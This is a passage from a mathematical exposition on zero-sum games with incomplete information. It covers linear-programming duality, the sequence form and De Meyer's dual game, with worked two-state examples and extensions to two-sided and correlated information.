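We could apply these programs to the table of player 1's plans, but it is better to keep the states apart. Let M_k(a, b) be the payoff in state k when player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b, and assume every state has positive probability. Player 1 chooses x_k(a), the probability of action a in state k, to

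maximise g subject to
Σ_k p_k · Σ_a x_k(a) · M_k(a, b) ≥ g for every action b,
Σ_a x_k(a) = 1 for every state k, and x ≥ 0.

For the dual, give each constraint on player 2's action b a multiplier y(b) ≥ 0. As before, these must sum to 1. Give the constraint that player 1's probabilities in state k sum to one a multiplier λ_k. Adding up the constraints on player 2's actions gives

g ≤ Σ_k Σ_a x_k(a) · [ p_k · Σ_b M_k(a, b) · y(b) ].

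If λ_k is at least as large as the bracket for every action a, the right-hand side is at most Σ_k λ_k, because the x_k(a) sum to 1 in each state. So the dual minimises Σ_k λ_k. Writing λ_k as p_k · β_k turns it into player 2's program:

minimise Σ_k p_k · β_k subject to
β_k ≥ Σ_b M_k(a, b) · y(b) for every state k and action a,
Σ_b y(b) = 1, and y ≥ 0.

Here y is player 2's mixed action. At the optimum, β_k is the largest payoff player 1 can get in state k against y, which is the state-by-state guarantee. Li and Shamma's programs for repeated games reduce to this pair when there is one stage.

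Each constraint now has a multiplier with a meaning in the game:

| Program | Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's | Action b leaves at least g | y(b), the probability that player 2 plays b |
| Player 1's | Probabilities in state k sum to 1 | p_k · β_k, what state k is worth to player 1, weighted by its probability |
| Player 2's | β_k covers action a in state k | p_k · x_k(a), the probability that the state is k and player 1 plays a |
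| Player 2's | Player 2's probabilities sum to 1 | v(p), the value of the game |

The weight p_k appears because extra probability in state k is useful only when chance draws that state. If player 1's probabilities in state k could sum to 1.1 instead of 1, the value would rise by about 0.1 · p_k · β_k.

Dividing the multipliers p_k · x_k(a) by their sum over the states gives Bayes's formula for the probability of state k after action a. Player 2 can therefore compute a belief without being told player 1's strategy. This belief assumes that player 1 plays the strategy the solver happened to return, an assumption that the security strategy y does not need.

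### The example solved

In the two-state example, let y be the probability that player 2 plays Left. In state 1 player 1 can get y by playing Top and nothing by playing Bottom. In state 2 Bottom yields 1 − y and Top yields nothing. So

β = (y, 1 − y),

and player 2 minimises p·y + (1 − p)·(1 − y). The coefficient of y is 2p − 1. If p < 1/2, player 2 should play Left for certain, which gives β = (1, 0) and the value p. If p > 1/2, player 2 should play Right, which gives β = (0, 1) and the value 1 − p. Either way v(p) = min(p, 1 − p), as the table of plans also gave.

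When p = 0.3, the weighted multipliers on player 1's state constraints are 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for state 1 and 0.7 × 0 = 0 for state 2, and they add up to the value. To check the multiplier for state 1, suppose player 1's probabilities there sum to 1.1. Playing Top with weight 1.1 raises the payoff against Left from 0.3 to 0.33, which is 0.3 times the extra 0.1. The payoff against Right is 0.7, so it does not limit what player 1 can guarantee. With the original constraints, player 1 could play Top in state 2 with probability up to 4/7 without lowering the guaranteed payoff, which is why extra probability in state 2 does not raise it.

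The list β also gives the slope of v. Suppose player 2 picks y for the prior p, but chance draws the state from a different prior q. Player 1 can still get no more than β_k in state k, so player 2 concedes at most q·β. Hence

v(q) ≤ q·β for every q, with equality at q = p.

As a function of q, the right-hand side is a straight line that lies on or above v and touches it at p. Its slope in the probability of state 1 is β₁ − β₂, which is 1 − 0 = 1 for p below 1/2 and 0 − 1 = −1 for p above 1/2, matching the slopes of min(p, 1 − p). The same argument works for any finite game. The value is concave in the prior because v is the pointwise minimum of a family of linear functions, one for each strategy of player 2.

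At p = 1/2 the objective p·y + (1 − p)·(1 − y) equals 1/2 for every y, so every mixture of Left and Right is optimal. Every β = (y, 1 − y) is therefore optimal too, and β₁ − β₂ = 2y − 1 takes every value from −1 to 1. These values are the slopes of the lines that touch v at its peak without crossing it. The shadow price of state 1 is not unique either. Adding probability to state 1 alone gains player 1 nothing, because Right still holds the payoff to 1/2, while removing 0.1 of probability from state 1 lowers the value by 0.1. The price can therefore be anything between 0 and 1.

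Because of this ambiguity, the belief is a poor guide for player 2 in the two-stage game. At a belief of 1/2, every second-stage y is optimal for the remaining stage, but the safe strategy needs β = (1/4, 3/4) after Top and β = (3/4, 1/4) after Bottom. Player 2 must get these lists from the rest of the strategy because the prior and the value do not determine them.

### Beliefs without a prior

Suppose now that there is no prior and player 1, who still learns the state, maximises the worst case over states. Let u_k be what player 1's strategy in state k guarantees. The program maximises g subject to g ≤ u_k for every state and the constraints that define each u_k. The multipliers on g ≤ u_k are nonnegative, and they sum to 1 because g has coefficient 1 in the objective. They therefore form a belief over states, which puts weight only on states where player 1's guarantee is lowest. In the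 example, player 1 can guarantee only 0 in each state, because player 2 may play Right in state 1 or Left in state 2, so every belief satisfies these conditions.

Player 2's version is more informative. Without a prior, player 2 minimises g subject to

Σ_b M_k(a, b) · y(b) ≤ g for every state k and action a.

The multipliers on these constraints again sum to 1, and summing them over the actions a gives a probability q_k for each state. In the example, the constraints that matter are y ≤ g and 1 − y ≤ g. The solution is y = g = 1/2, and each constraint has multiplier 1/2, so q = (1/2, 1/2), the prior at which v is highest. In general, q also maximizes v, because exchanging the minimum over y with the maximum over q turns player 2's worst case into the maximum of v(q). Statisticians would call this q a least favourable prior.

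### Several stages and the sequence form

With more stages, a program written directly in terms of behaviour strategies is no longer linear, because it contains products of variables. For example, the probability that player 1 plays Top twice is the probability of Top at the first stage times the probability of Top after Top. Listing all the plans avoids these products, but the list soon becomes too long.

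The sequence form avoids both problems. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, replaces plans with sequences of a player's own moves and gives each sequence a realisation weight: the product of the probabilities with which the player makes those moves. The weight is one variable, so the product disappears. Let r(h) be the weight of a sequence h. The weights of a valid strategy are nonnegative and satisfy

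r(∅) = 1, and Σ_a r(h, a) = r(h) for every sequence h,

where ∅ is the empty sequence and (h, a) is h followed by a. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, describes the weights as flows of probability. One unit enters at the start, and at each decision it splits among the actions. To recover the behaviour strategy we divide: the probability of a after h is r(h, a)/r(h).

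The probability of reaching a given end of the game is the product of the probability of chance's moves, player 1's realisation weight and player 2's realisation weight. If we hold one player's weights fixed, the expected payoff is linear in the other's. The weights also obey linear constraints, so duality applies as it did to a table.

Using realisation weights also removes the averaging problem that kept Sion's theorem from applying to behaviour strategies. Averaging the realisation weights of two strategies has the same effect as tossing a coin before the game to choose between them, so the payoff is the average of their payoffs.

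The resulting program grows in proportion to the game tree, the diagram of all possible courses of play. Koller and Megiddo (1992) had already given an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree if the players have perfect recall. They also proved that, without perfect recall, deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

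### Dropping player 2's past actions

A standard sequence-form program distinguishes all histories of both players' moves, although both players have security strategies that ignore player 2's past moves. Li and Shamma show that if one player ignores these moves, the other has a best reply that ignores them too. The program can therefore leave player 2's moves out of the histories.

The standard construction requires perfect recall, which player 2 lacks when ignoring its own past moves. Li and Shamma avoid this problem by using the fact that payoffs add up across stages. Let y_h be player 2's probabilities for the next action after player 1's moves h. Neither player reacts to that action later, so it affects only the payoff of its own stage. Against a full sequence of player 1's moves in state k, player 2 therefore concedes a sum of stage payoffs, each linear in a single y_h. The sum contains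 no products of player 2's probabilities, so player 2 needs no realisation weights.

Player 2's program is to choose the y_h and β to

minimise Σ_k p_k · β_k subject to β_k ≥ the total payoff of each full sequence in state k.

For two stages of the example, let y₀ be the probability of Left at the first stage, and y_T and y_B the probabilities of Left after Top and after Bottom. The constraints are:

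| Player 1's moves | State 1: β₁ is at least | State 2: β₂ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Top | y₀ + y_T | 0 |
| Top, Bottom | y₀ | 1 − y_T |
| Bottom, Top | y_B | 1 − y₀ |
| Bottom, Bottom | 0 | 2 − y₀ − y_B |

With y₀ = 1/2, y_T = 1/4 and y_B = 3/4, both entries of β are 3/4, so at p = 1/2 player 2 concedes 3/4. To see that no choice does better, take the constraints for (Top, Top) and (Bottom, Top) in state 1 and for (Top, Bottom) and (Bottom, Bottom) in state 2. Multiply each by 1/4 and add:

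(β₁ + β₂)/2 ≥ (1/4) · (y₀ + y_T + y_B + 1 − y_T + 2 − y₀ − y_B) = 3/4.

All of player 2's probabilities cancel. Each multiplier of 1/4 is the joint probability of a state and a sequence, which is the state's probability of 1/2 times the sequence's realisation weight of 1/2. These multipliers describe player 1's security strategy, which is to toss a coin at the first stage and then play the action that can win.

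Player 1's program uses realisation weights r_k(h), one set for each state. After each history h, let g_h be a lower bound on the payoff of the next stage, already multiplied by the probability of h. Player 1 maximises the sum of all the g_h subject to

Σ_k p_k · Σ_a r_k(h, a) · M_k(a, b) ≥ g_h for every history h and action b,

together with the rules for realisation weights. In the two-stage solution at p = 1/2 there are three such bounds, one for the start and one after each first move. Each is 1/4, and they add up to 3/4.

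The multiplier on the constraint for h and b is the probability that player 2 plays b after h. The multiplier on the splitting rule for state k and history h, divided by p_k, is a continuation value, the most that player 1 can still win in state k after h against player 2's strategy. It equals the maximum, over player 1's next action, of the payoff at that stage plus the continuation value that follows. At the start it is β_k. In the example, the continuation values after Top are 1/4 in state 1 and 3/4 in state 2, and after Bottom they are 3/4 and 1/4.

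Leaving out player 2's moves makes a large difference. With two states and two actions for each player, the sizes are:

| Stages | Histories of both players' moves | Histories of player 1's moves | Variables in player 1's program | Variables in player 2's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 37 | 16 |
| 10 | 349,525 | 1,023 | 5,117 | 2,048 |
| 20 | about 367 billion | 1,048,575 | 5,242,877 | 2,097,152 |

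In general, with |K| states, |A| actions for player 1, |B| actions for player 2 and N stages, player 2's program has |B| · (1 + |A| + … + |A|^(N−1)) + |K| variables and |K| · |A|^N payoff constraints. Both programs grow linearly in the number of states and the number of player 2's actions, whereas the standard sequence form grows polynomially in the latter. The programs therefore stay manageable over a few stages even when player 2 has many actions, as in Li and Shamma's test game, where an intruder chooses among network links.

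The number of stages remains the obstacle, because each extra stage multiplies the size of the program by roughly |A|. Thirty stages of the two-state example would need more than two billion variables for player 2. In *LP Formulations of sufficient statistic based strategies*, Orpa and Li (2020) find the same exponential growth when both players have private, changing states, so they solve a series of short games instead. Once the program is solved, player 2 must also store a separate mixed action for every sequence of moves that player 1 might make, which takes a lot of memory in a long game.

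## The dual game for a player who does not know the state

Player 2's linear program gives a long table of mixed actions. Unlike player 1, player 2 cannot replace the table with the belief. Bernard De Meyer found a summary of the past that player 2 can compute. His paper *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* (1996) introduced dual games to calculate the uninformed player's optimal strategies explicitly and to study their "Markovian" form, in which play depends on the past only through the current values of a few variables, here a list of numbers, one for each state.

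### The rules

The dual game changes the original game, now called the primal game, in two ways. Player 1, rather than chance, chooses the state k, possibly at random. Player 1 also receives μ_k for choosing state k, on top of the ordinary payoff. The list μ, called the vector payoff, is fixed before play, and both players know it. Player 2 still does not see k, and the stages proceed as before.

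If player 1 chooses state k with probability p_k and then plays σ, the expected payoff is

p·μ + γ(p, σ, τ), where p·μ = Σ_k p_k · μ_k.

A negative entry of μ is a fee for entering that state. Suppose the players play the two-state example once with μ = (−1, 0). Player 1 must pay 1 to enter state 1 and can win at most 1 there, while state 2 is free. If player 2 always plays Left, player 1 gets at most −1 + 1 = 0 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the dual game has value 0. With μ = (0, 0), both states are free, and player 2 has to guard against both. Player 2 then does best by tossing a coin to choose between Left and Right, which concedes 1/2.

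In the primal game, player 2 wants a low average payoff over the states, weighted by the prior p. The dual game has no prior, so player 2 tries to make the worst state as good as possible after the fees. With the right fees, some strategy solves both problems, and most of the theory concerns how to find those fees.

### The dual value

Recall that β_k(τ) is the most that player 1 can get in state k against τ. With prior p, player 2 therefore concedes p·β(τ), and

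v(p) = min over τ of p·β(τ).

This is a minimum of functions linear in p, which is why v is concave. In the dual game player 1 goes to whichever state pays most, so the dual value is

w(μ) = min over τ of max over k of [μ_k + β_k(τ)].

We can also compute w from v:

min over τ of max over k of [μ_k + β_k(τ)]
= min over τ of max over p of p·(μ + β(τ))
= max over p of min over τ of p·(μ + β(τ))
= max over p of [v(p) + p·μ].

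The first equality holds because an average of numbers is never larger than the largest of them. The last is the definition of v. Only the middle equality, which exchanges the minimum and the maximum, needs a minimax theorem.

Sion's theorem applies there because the priors and player 2's mixed strategies both form convex sets, the set of priors is compact, and the expression is linear in p and convex in τ. The convexity in τ holds because each β_k(τ) is the maximum of several functions that are linear in τ, one for each reply of player 1. For an expression that is concave in p and convex in τ, the Kneser–Fan version of the theorem requires semicontinuity only in p, which follows from linearity on the simplex. The set of strategies τ therefore need not be compact. With infinitely many stages, the exchange still works if payoffs are bounded, although the minimum over τ may become an infimum.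 *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* uses Sion's theorem at the same point in its proof.

Player 2's strategy set must be convex. Suppose player 2 could not mix between Left and Right in the one-stage example. Left gives β = (1, 0) and Right gives β = (0, 1). With μ = (0, 0), player 1 can get 1 against either column, so the min-max side is 1, but the max-min side is the maximum of min(p, 1 − p) over p, which is 1/2.

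None of this requires the primal game to have a value. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton state the relation both for the min-max values of the two games and for their max-min values. The max-min version doesn't require exchanging a minimum and a maximum, because player 1 chooses both the state and the strategy, and two maxima can be taken in either order.

For a finite game, the dual value is again the solution of a linear program. Player 2's program from the primal game minimises p·β subject to constraints that tie β to player 2's probabilities. Li and Shamma keep those constraints and change the objective:

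minimise L subject to μ_k + β_k ≤ L for every state k.

The multipliers on the new constraints are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over states, which player 1 should use to choose the state. A solver for the dual game therefore returns the prior, which is given in the primal game.

### Recovering the primal value

The formula for w implies that

v(q) ≤ w(μ) − q·μ for every prior q and every vector μ.

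For fixed μ, the right-hand side is linear in q. With two states, its graph is a straight line that lies on or above the graph of v and touches it at the prior where v(q) + q·μ is largest. So μ determines the line's slope, and w(μ) determines its height given that slope.

In convex analysis this construction is the Fenchel conjugate. The conjugate of a function f is

f*(z) = sup over q of [q·z − f(q)].

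Take f = −v on the set of priors, and let f be infinite elsewhere. Then f* = w. As *Stochastic differential games with asymmetric information* recalls, taking the conjugate of a convex function twice gives back the original function. (In general the function must also be lower semicontinuous.) Our f is convex because v is concave, and v is continuous, since a small change in the prior can change the expected payoff only slightly. The second conjugate therefore gives −v(p) = sup over μ of [p·μ − w(μ)], or

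v(p) = min over μ of [w(μ) − p·μ].

With two states, this means that we can rebuild v by drawing every line that touches its graph from above and taking the lowest one at each p. This works because v is concave. If v had a dip, all of these lines would lie above v there, and the formula would return the smallest concave function above v instead.

This formula appeared earlier as an application of Sion's theorem. We can now read the list μ as the fees and bonuses in a game.

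In the one-stage example v(p) = min(p, 1 − p). The graph of v(p) + p·μ_1 + (1 − p)·μ_2 consists of two straight pieces that meet at p = 1/2, so its maximum is at 0, 1/2 or 1. The values there are μ_2, (μ_1 + μ_2 + 1)/2 and μ_1. The largest of these is

w_1(μ) = (μ_1 + μ_2 + max(1, |μ_1 − μ_2|))/2.

Minimizing w_1(μ) − p·μ over μ recovers the value of the original game at p. For p = 0.3 and d = μ_1 − μ_2, this expression equals 0.2 · d + max(1, |d|)/2. Its minimum is 0.3, the correct value, at d = −1. The vector μ = (−1, 0) from above has d = −1, so it attains this minimum.

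Only the difference between the dual value w(μ) and the average p·μ matters here. Adding the same constant to every entry of μ raises both by that constant, so their difference does not change.

### Choosing the vector

Let τ* be a security strategy for player 2 in the primal game with prior p, so that p·β(τ*) = v(p). Set

μ* = −β(τ*).

In each state, player 1 now pays a fee equal to the most that τ* would let player 1 win there. This vector attains the minimum in the formula for v(p), and the dual game at μ* is worth exactly 0. The proof compares two bounds:

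- If player 2 plays τ*, player 1 gets at most μ*_k + β_k(τ*) = 0 in every state. So w(μ*) ≤ 0.
- The inequality between v and w gives w(μ*) ≥ v(p) + p·μ* = v(p) − p·β(τ*) = 0.

Hence w(μ*) = 0, and w(μ*) − p·μ* = p·β(τ*) = v(p). Li and Shamma prove this for the discounted game. Since v(p) never exceeds w(μ) − p·μ, the argument also gives a second proof of the formula for v(p) whenever player 2 has a security strategy, and this proof does not use the theorem on conjugates.

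The strategies carry over as well. Let μ be any vector that attains the minimum for the prior p, and let τ⁺ be an optimal strategy for player 2 in the dual game at μ. Whichever state player 1 chooses, player 1 gets no more than the dual value, so

μ_k + β_k(τ⁺) ≤ w(μ) for every state k.

Multiply each inequality by p_k and add them up. The result is

p·β(τ⁺) ≤ w(μ) − p·μ = v(p).

Every strategy of player 2 concedes at least v(p) in the worst case, so τ⁺ is a security strategy in the primal game. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton give the approximate version, in which a strategy within ε of optimal in the dual game is also within ε of optimal in the primal game. This is useful in infinite games, where an exactly optimal strategy may not exist.

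For the vector μ* = −β(τ*), the dual value is 0, so β_k(τ⁺) ≤ β_k(τ*) for every k. The strategy τ⁺ from the dual game therefore concedes no more than τ* in any state, even one with prior probability zero.

Player 2 can find μ* without first computing τ*, even though μ* is defined using τ*. This matters because a player who already has τ* doesn't need another security strategy. To start the dual game, player 2 needs only the entries of μ*, one number per state. These are the negatives of the slopes of v at p, and player 2 can get them from the multipliers on the state constraints in player 1's linear program. Player 2 can also minimise w(μ) − p·μ directly, which is a convex problem because w is a maximum of functions linear in μ. Player 2 can then update the vector during play and never has to store the table.

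### Playing with the wrong vector

If the vector μ does not attain the minimum, the inequality p·β(τ⁺) ≤ w(μ) − p·μ still holds, but its right-hand side is larger than v(p). The inequality then bounds player 2's loss from above but does not guarantee that the strategy is optimal.

In the one-stage version of the example, with p = 0.3 and μ = (0, 0), player 2's optimal strategy in the dual game is to toss a coin between Left and Right. This concedes 0.5 in the primal game, which equals the bound, whereas Right would concede 0.7 and Left only 0.3. The bound can also be much higher than what the strategy concedes. With μ = (−5, 0), the penalty on state 1 is so large that player 2 can ignore that state and play Left. Left is optimal in the primal game for p = 0.3 and concedes 0.3, but the bound is 0 − 0.3 · (−5) = 1.5, more than player 1 could win in one stage.

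Every vector μ attains the minimum for some prior. If q is a prior at which v(q) + q·μ is largest, then w(μ) − q·μ = v(q), so μ attains the minimum for q. Using the wrong vector therefore means preparing for the wrong prior. For example, the vector (0, 0) attains the minimum for the prior 1/2, for which tossing a coin is optimal.

An approximate vector μ still gives an approximate guarantee. If each entry is off by at most δ, then w(μ) and p·μ each change by at most δ, so the bound rises by at most 2δ.

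### One stage at a time

Let G(a, y) be the list of expected stage payoffs, one for each state, when player 1 plays a and player 2 uses the mixed action y:

G_k(a, y) = Σ_b y(b) · M_k(a, b).

Write w_n for the dual value with n stages left. With no stages left, player 1 simply takes the largest entry of the vector, so w_0(μ) = max over k of μ_k. For longer games,

w_{n+1}(μ) = min over y of max over a of w_n(μ + G(a, y)).

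To derive this, split player 2's strategy into the first mixed action y and a continuation τ_a for each move a that player 1 might make. In state k, player 1 chooses a, collects G_k(a, y) and then gets at most β_k(τ_a). Therefore

w_{n+1}(μ) = min over y and all the τ_a of max over a of max over k of [μ_k + G_k(a, y) + β_k(τ_a)].

Each continuation τ_a matters only after move a, so Player 2 can choose the best continuation for each a separately. For a given a, Player 2 chooses τ_a to minimize the maximum over k of (μ_k + G_k(a, y)) + β_k(τ_a). The resulting minimum is the n-stage dual value at the vector μ + G(a, y). This step uses no minimax theorem.

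The derivation assumed that the continuation does not depend on player 2's own first action b. Player 2 loses nothing under this restriction. If a strategy continues differently after different actions b, player 2 can instead forget b, secretly draw a new action from y, and continue as if that had been the first action. Player 1 then no longer knows which continuation to expect and can do no better in any state than before. *Duality and Markovian strategies* uses De Meyer's dual game to prove that the uninformed player can also ignore its own past moves in finitely repeated stochastic games, where the state may change.

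The recursion gives player 2 a procedure. Start with μ*. At each stage, find the y that attains the minimum, draw an action from it, observe player 1's move a, and replace μ with

μ + G(a, y).

Player 2 can compute this update from player 1's public move a, player 2's own choice y and the payoff tables, which both players know. The update does not require player 1's strategy, the state or the payoffs so far, none of which player 2 can see. It also does not depend on the action that player 2 drew. If player 2 tosses a coin in the example and player 1 plays Top, the vector increases by (1/2, 0), whichever way the coin landed. The update uses the expected payoff because the guarantee is about expected totals, payoffs add up across stages, and player 1 had to move before seeing the coin.

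The primal value also obeys a recursion, but the recursion depends on the belief, so player 2 cannot follow it during play. When both sides have private information, neither player can compute the full belief. *Duality and optimal strategies in the finitely repeated zero-sum games* describes the usual proof of the recursion as in a sense non-constructive, because it shows that the players cannot guarantee more than the formula gives but does not show how they can guarantee that much.

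Laraki and Sorin point out another advantage in their survey *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games*. A belief can jump from 1/2 to 1 after one revealing move, whereas the vector changes by at most one stage payoff. If we average payoffs over n stages, each step is of order 1/n, so the path of the vector becomes smooth as n grows. In *“Cav u” and the Dual Game*, De Meyer and Dinah Rosenberg used duality to give a new proof of Aumann and Maschler's formula for the long-run value.

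### The discounted game

When stage t has weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), Li and Shamma give the recursion

w(μ) = min over y of max over a of (1 − λ) · w((μ + λ · G(a, y))/(1 − λ)).

The first stage has weight λ and all later stages together have weight 1 − λ. Dividing by 1 − λ gives player 2 the same infinite game with a new, rescaled vector, which Li and Shamma call the anti-discounted regret. The function w is the same on both sides of the equation, so player 2 can decide what to play from the vector alone, without counting stages.

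The function w is now unknown, so Li and Shamma replace it with the dual value of a game that stops after N stages, and they also compute the starting vector from a truncated game. They show that the largest error in the dual value, over all vectors, equals the largest error in the primal value, over all priors. If two functions v and v′ never differ by more than ε, then the maxima over p of v(p) + p·μ and v′(p) + p·μ cannot differ by more than ε, so the dual error is at most the primal error. The formula for v gives the reverse inequality in the same way. If stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1, stopping after N stages therefore changes both values by at most (1 − λ)^N.

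### Solving the example with two stages

In the example, G(Top, y) = (y, 0) and G(Bottom, y) = (0, 1 − y), where y is the probability of Left. With one stage left, player 2 minimises the larger of μ_1 + y and μ_2 + 1 − y. If the entries of μ differ by at most 1, the two are equal at

y = (1 + μ_2 − μ_1)/2.

If μ_1 is larger than μ_2 by more than 1, player 2 plays Right. If μ_2 is larger by more than 1, player 2 plays Left. Substituting these choices gives the formula for w_1 that we found from the primal value.

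With two stages,

w_2(μ) = min over y of the larger of w_1(μ_1 + y, μ_2) and w_1(μ_1, μ_2 + 1 − y).

Since max(1, |μ_1 − μ_2|) is at least 1, the formula for w_1 shows that these two terms are at least

(μ_1 + μ_2 + 1 + y)/2 and (μ_1 + μ_2 + 2 − y)/2.

The larger of the two bounds is smallest at y = 1/2, where both equal (μ_1 + μ_2)/2 + 3/4. If μ_1 and μ_2 differ by at most 1/2, the bounds are exact at y = 1/2, and so

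w_2(μ) = (μ_1 + μ_2)/2 + 3/4.

At p = 1/2, we subtract p·μ = (μ_1 + μ_2)/2. The result is 3/4 for these vectors and at least 3/4 for all others, so v_2(1/2) = 3/4, as in the primal game.

Among the vectors that attain the minimum, take μ* = (−3/4, −3/4), for which the dual value is 0. Player 2 begins with a fair coin, as we have just seen. If player 1 plays Top, the vector becomes (−1/4, −3/4) and the rule for the last stage gives y = (1 − 3/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/4. If player 1 plays Bottom, it becomes (−3/4, −1/4) and the rule gives y = 3/4. The full course of play is:

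| Player 1's moves | Vector after stage 1 | Probability of Left at stage 2 | Vector after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Top | (−1/4, −3/4) | 1/4 | (0, −3/4) |
| Top, Bottom | (−1/4, −3/4) | 1/4 | (−1/4, 0) |
| Bottom, Top | (−3/4, −1/4) | 3/4 | (0, −1/4) |
| Bottom, Bottom | (−3/4, −1/4) | 3/4 | (−3/4, 0) |

We can read −μ_k as a budget, the amount that player 2 can still concede in state k. Both budgets start at 3/4. Playing Top against a coin toss takes 1/2 from the budget for state 1 and nothing from the budget for state 2, so player 2 must then be more careful about state 1 and plays Left less often. No entry of μ ends above 0, so player 2 never concedes more than 3/4 in either state.

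The primal computation gives the same result. Adding 3/4 to the entries in the last column gives the total payoff of each sequence in each state, and these totals are the right-hand sides of player 2's constraints in the linear program. The probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4 also solve the program, and the budgets after the first stage, (1/4, 3/4) after Top and (3/4, 1/4) after Bottom, are the program's continuation values. The vector thus distinguishes the two histories even though the belief is the same after both.

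The dual recursion also gives the value at every other prior. With d = |μ_1 − μ_2|, carrying out the minimisation for all vectors gives

w_2(μ) = (μ_1 + μ_2)/2 + max(3/4, (4 + d)/6, d/2),

and converting back gives

v_2(p) = min(2p, (1 + p)/2, (2 − p)/2, 2(1 − p)).

At p = 0.4, for example, the value is 0.7 and μ* = (−1, −1/2). Player 2 again starts with a fair coin. After Top, the vector is (−1/2, −1/2) and player 2 tosses another coin. After Bottom, it is (−1, 0) and player 2 always plays Left. With this strategy, player 2 concedes at most 1 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2, so the expected payoff is at most 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 1/2 = 0.7.

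Player 2 can concede more by starting from the wrong vector. Suppose the prior is 1/2 but player 2 starts from μ = (−1, 0). Following the recursion, player 2 then plays Left with probability 2/3 at the first stage, 2/3 again after Top, and 1 after Bottom. Player 1 can get 4/3 in state 1 and 1/3 in state 2, an average of 5/6 instead of 3/4. The same strategy would be optimal if the prior were 1/3, and player 2 would then concede 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3.

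### Names for the vector

Papers on dual games use several names and sign conventions for μ. In Ghimire and colleagues' work, for instance, the informed player minimises a cost. Their value is therefore −v and its conjugate is w, so their dual variable is our μ even though every payoff has the opposite sign.

| Work | Name | Relation to μ |
|---|---|---|
| Orpa and Li | Vector payoff | μ |
| Li and Shamma | Initial regret; anti-discounted regret after rescaling | μ |
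| Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton | Cost of choosing a state | −μ |
| Ghimire and colleagues | Dual variable | μ, after turning costs into payoffs |

μ is called a "vector payoff" because the rules of the dual game treat it as an extra payoff. "Regret" refers to the optimal starting vector. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* defines the regret in each state k as 0 minus the payoff that player 2's security strategy allows in that state, which gives −β_k(τ*).

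In statistics, regret is measured against a different baseline, the best result available to someone who knew the state. The two kinds of regret can differ in size as well as sign. In the example they differ only in sign, because a player 2 who knew the state could hold player 1 to 0 by playing Right in state 1 or Left in state 2.

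## Proofs for two-sided information, changing states and continuous time

So far we have assumed that player 2 has no private information, the state is fixed, and play proceeds in stages. The duality argument still works when we drop these assumptions one at a time, but player 2 usually has to track more than the vector μ. In continuous time, the argument proves that a value exists but does not give the strategies.

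### Private information on both sides

Suppose player 2 also has a type ℓ, which player 1 does not know, and the payoff table M_kℓ depends on both types. Chance draws k from p and, independently, ℓ from q. For fixed q, let β_k(τ) be the most that player 1 can get in state k against τ, averaged over player 2's types. Then v(p, q) is again the minimum over τ of p·β(τ), so it is concave in p. By the same argument with the players exchanged, v(p, q) is a maximum of functions linear in q, so it is convex in q.

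There are therefore two dual games. In the first, player 1 chooses k and receives μ_k while chance still draws ℓ, and player 2's optimal strategy carries over to the original game. In the second, player 2 chooses ℓ, and player 1's optimal strategy carries over. The two games are symmetric, so we can consider only the first.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir found a recursion for v that uses the belief about the pair (k, ℓ), but neither player can compute that belief during play. Bernard De Meyer and Alexandre Marino found a recursion that player 2 can follow, in *Duality and optimal strategies in the finitely repeated zero-sum games* (2005).

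Let y_ℓ(b) be the probability that player 2 plays b when the type is ℓ, and let ȳ(b) be its average over q. Let q_b be the belief about ℓ after b, which player 2 can compute from player 2's own strategy. G(a, y) is the list of expected stage payoffs, one for each k, now averaged over ℓ as well. For total payoffs the recursion is

w_{n+1}(μ, q) = min over y and the μ_ab of max over a of Σ_b ȳ(b) · w_n(μ_ab, q_b),

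subject to Σ_b ȳ(b) · μ_ab = μ + G(a, y) for every a.

With information on both sides, there is a new vector for each action that player 2 might draw, and their average is μ + G(a, y), which was the single new vector when information was on one side. Player 2's action now reveals something about ℓ, so player 2 may want to concede more in state 1 after Left and less after Right. If player 2 has only one type, the action reveals nothing. Spreading the vectors out then cannot lower the average of w_n, because w_n is convex in μ, so the old rule applies again.

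Player 2 can split the vector this way because of a property of sums of concave functions. After player 1 plays a, the expected future payoff is Σ_b ȳ(b) · v_n(p_a, q_b), where p_a is the belief about k. Each term is concave in p_a. If a linear function lies above each term, the sum of these functions lies above the total. Conversely, any linear function that touches the total from above is a sum of linear functions that each touch one term from above at the same point. Player 2 can therefore choose one vector for each action without knowing p_a.

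This makes the proof constructive. Player 2 solves the minimisation, draws b from y_ℓ, observes a, and takes μ_ab and q_b into the next stage. The resulting strategy is optimal in a game of any fixed length, whereas Heuer's earlier construction was only nearly optimal, with an error that vanished as the game grew longer. De Meyer and Marino's proof also covers infinite sets of actions.

Player 2 can always choose to hide ℓ for a stage by using the same mixed action y for every type. This gives an upper bound:

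w_{n+1}(μ, q) ≤ min over y of max over a of w_n(μ + G(a, y), q).

Equality holds exactly when player 2 loses nothing by hiding ℓ at this stage. The continuous-time proofs rely mainly on a version of this inequality.

### Correlated types

Independence is a strong assumption. For example, a doctor and an insurer may each have private information about the same patient, which makes their types correlated. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton handle this case by splitting the joint distribution of (k, ℓ) into the marginal probabilities p of the states k and the conditional probabilities Q(ℓ|k).

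If we hold Q fixed, the draw of ℓ becomes part of the rules of the game in state k. Formally, only k is then uncertain, so v is concave in p and we can take the conjugate in p as before. We have to hold Q fixed because v need not be concave in Q. For example, if player 1 has only one type, Q is the prior over ℓ, and v is convex in it.

In the two-state example, suppose player 2 gets a signal that matches the state with probability 3/4, and player 1 knows the state but not the signal. With one stage, the value is min(p, 1/4, 1 − p), which is concave in p. When p is between 1/4 and 3/4, player 2 does best to follow the signal, and the value is below the original value min(p, 1 − p).

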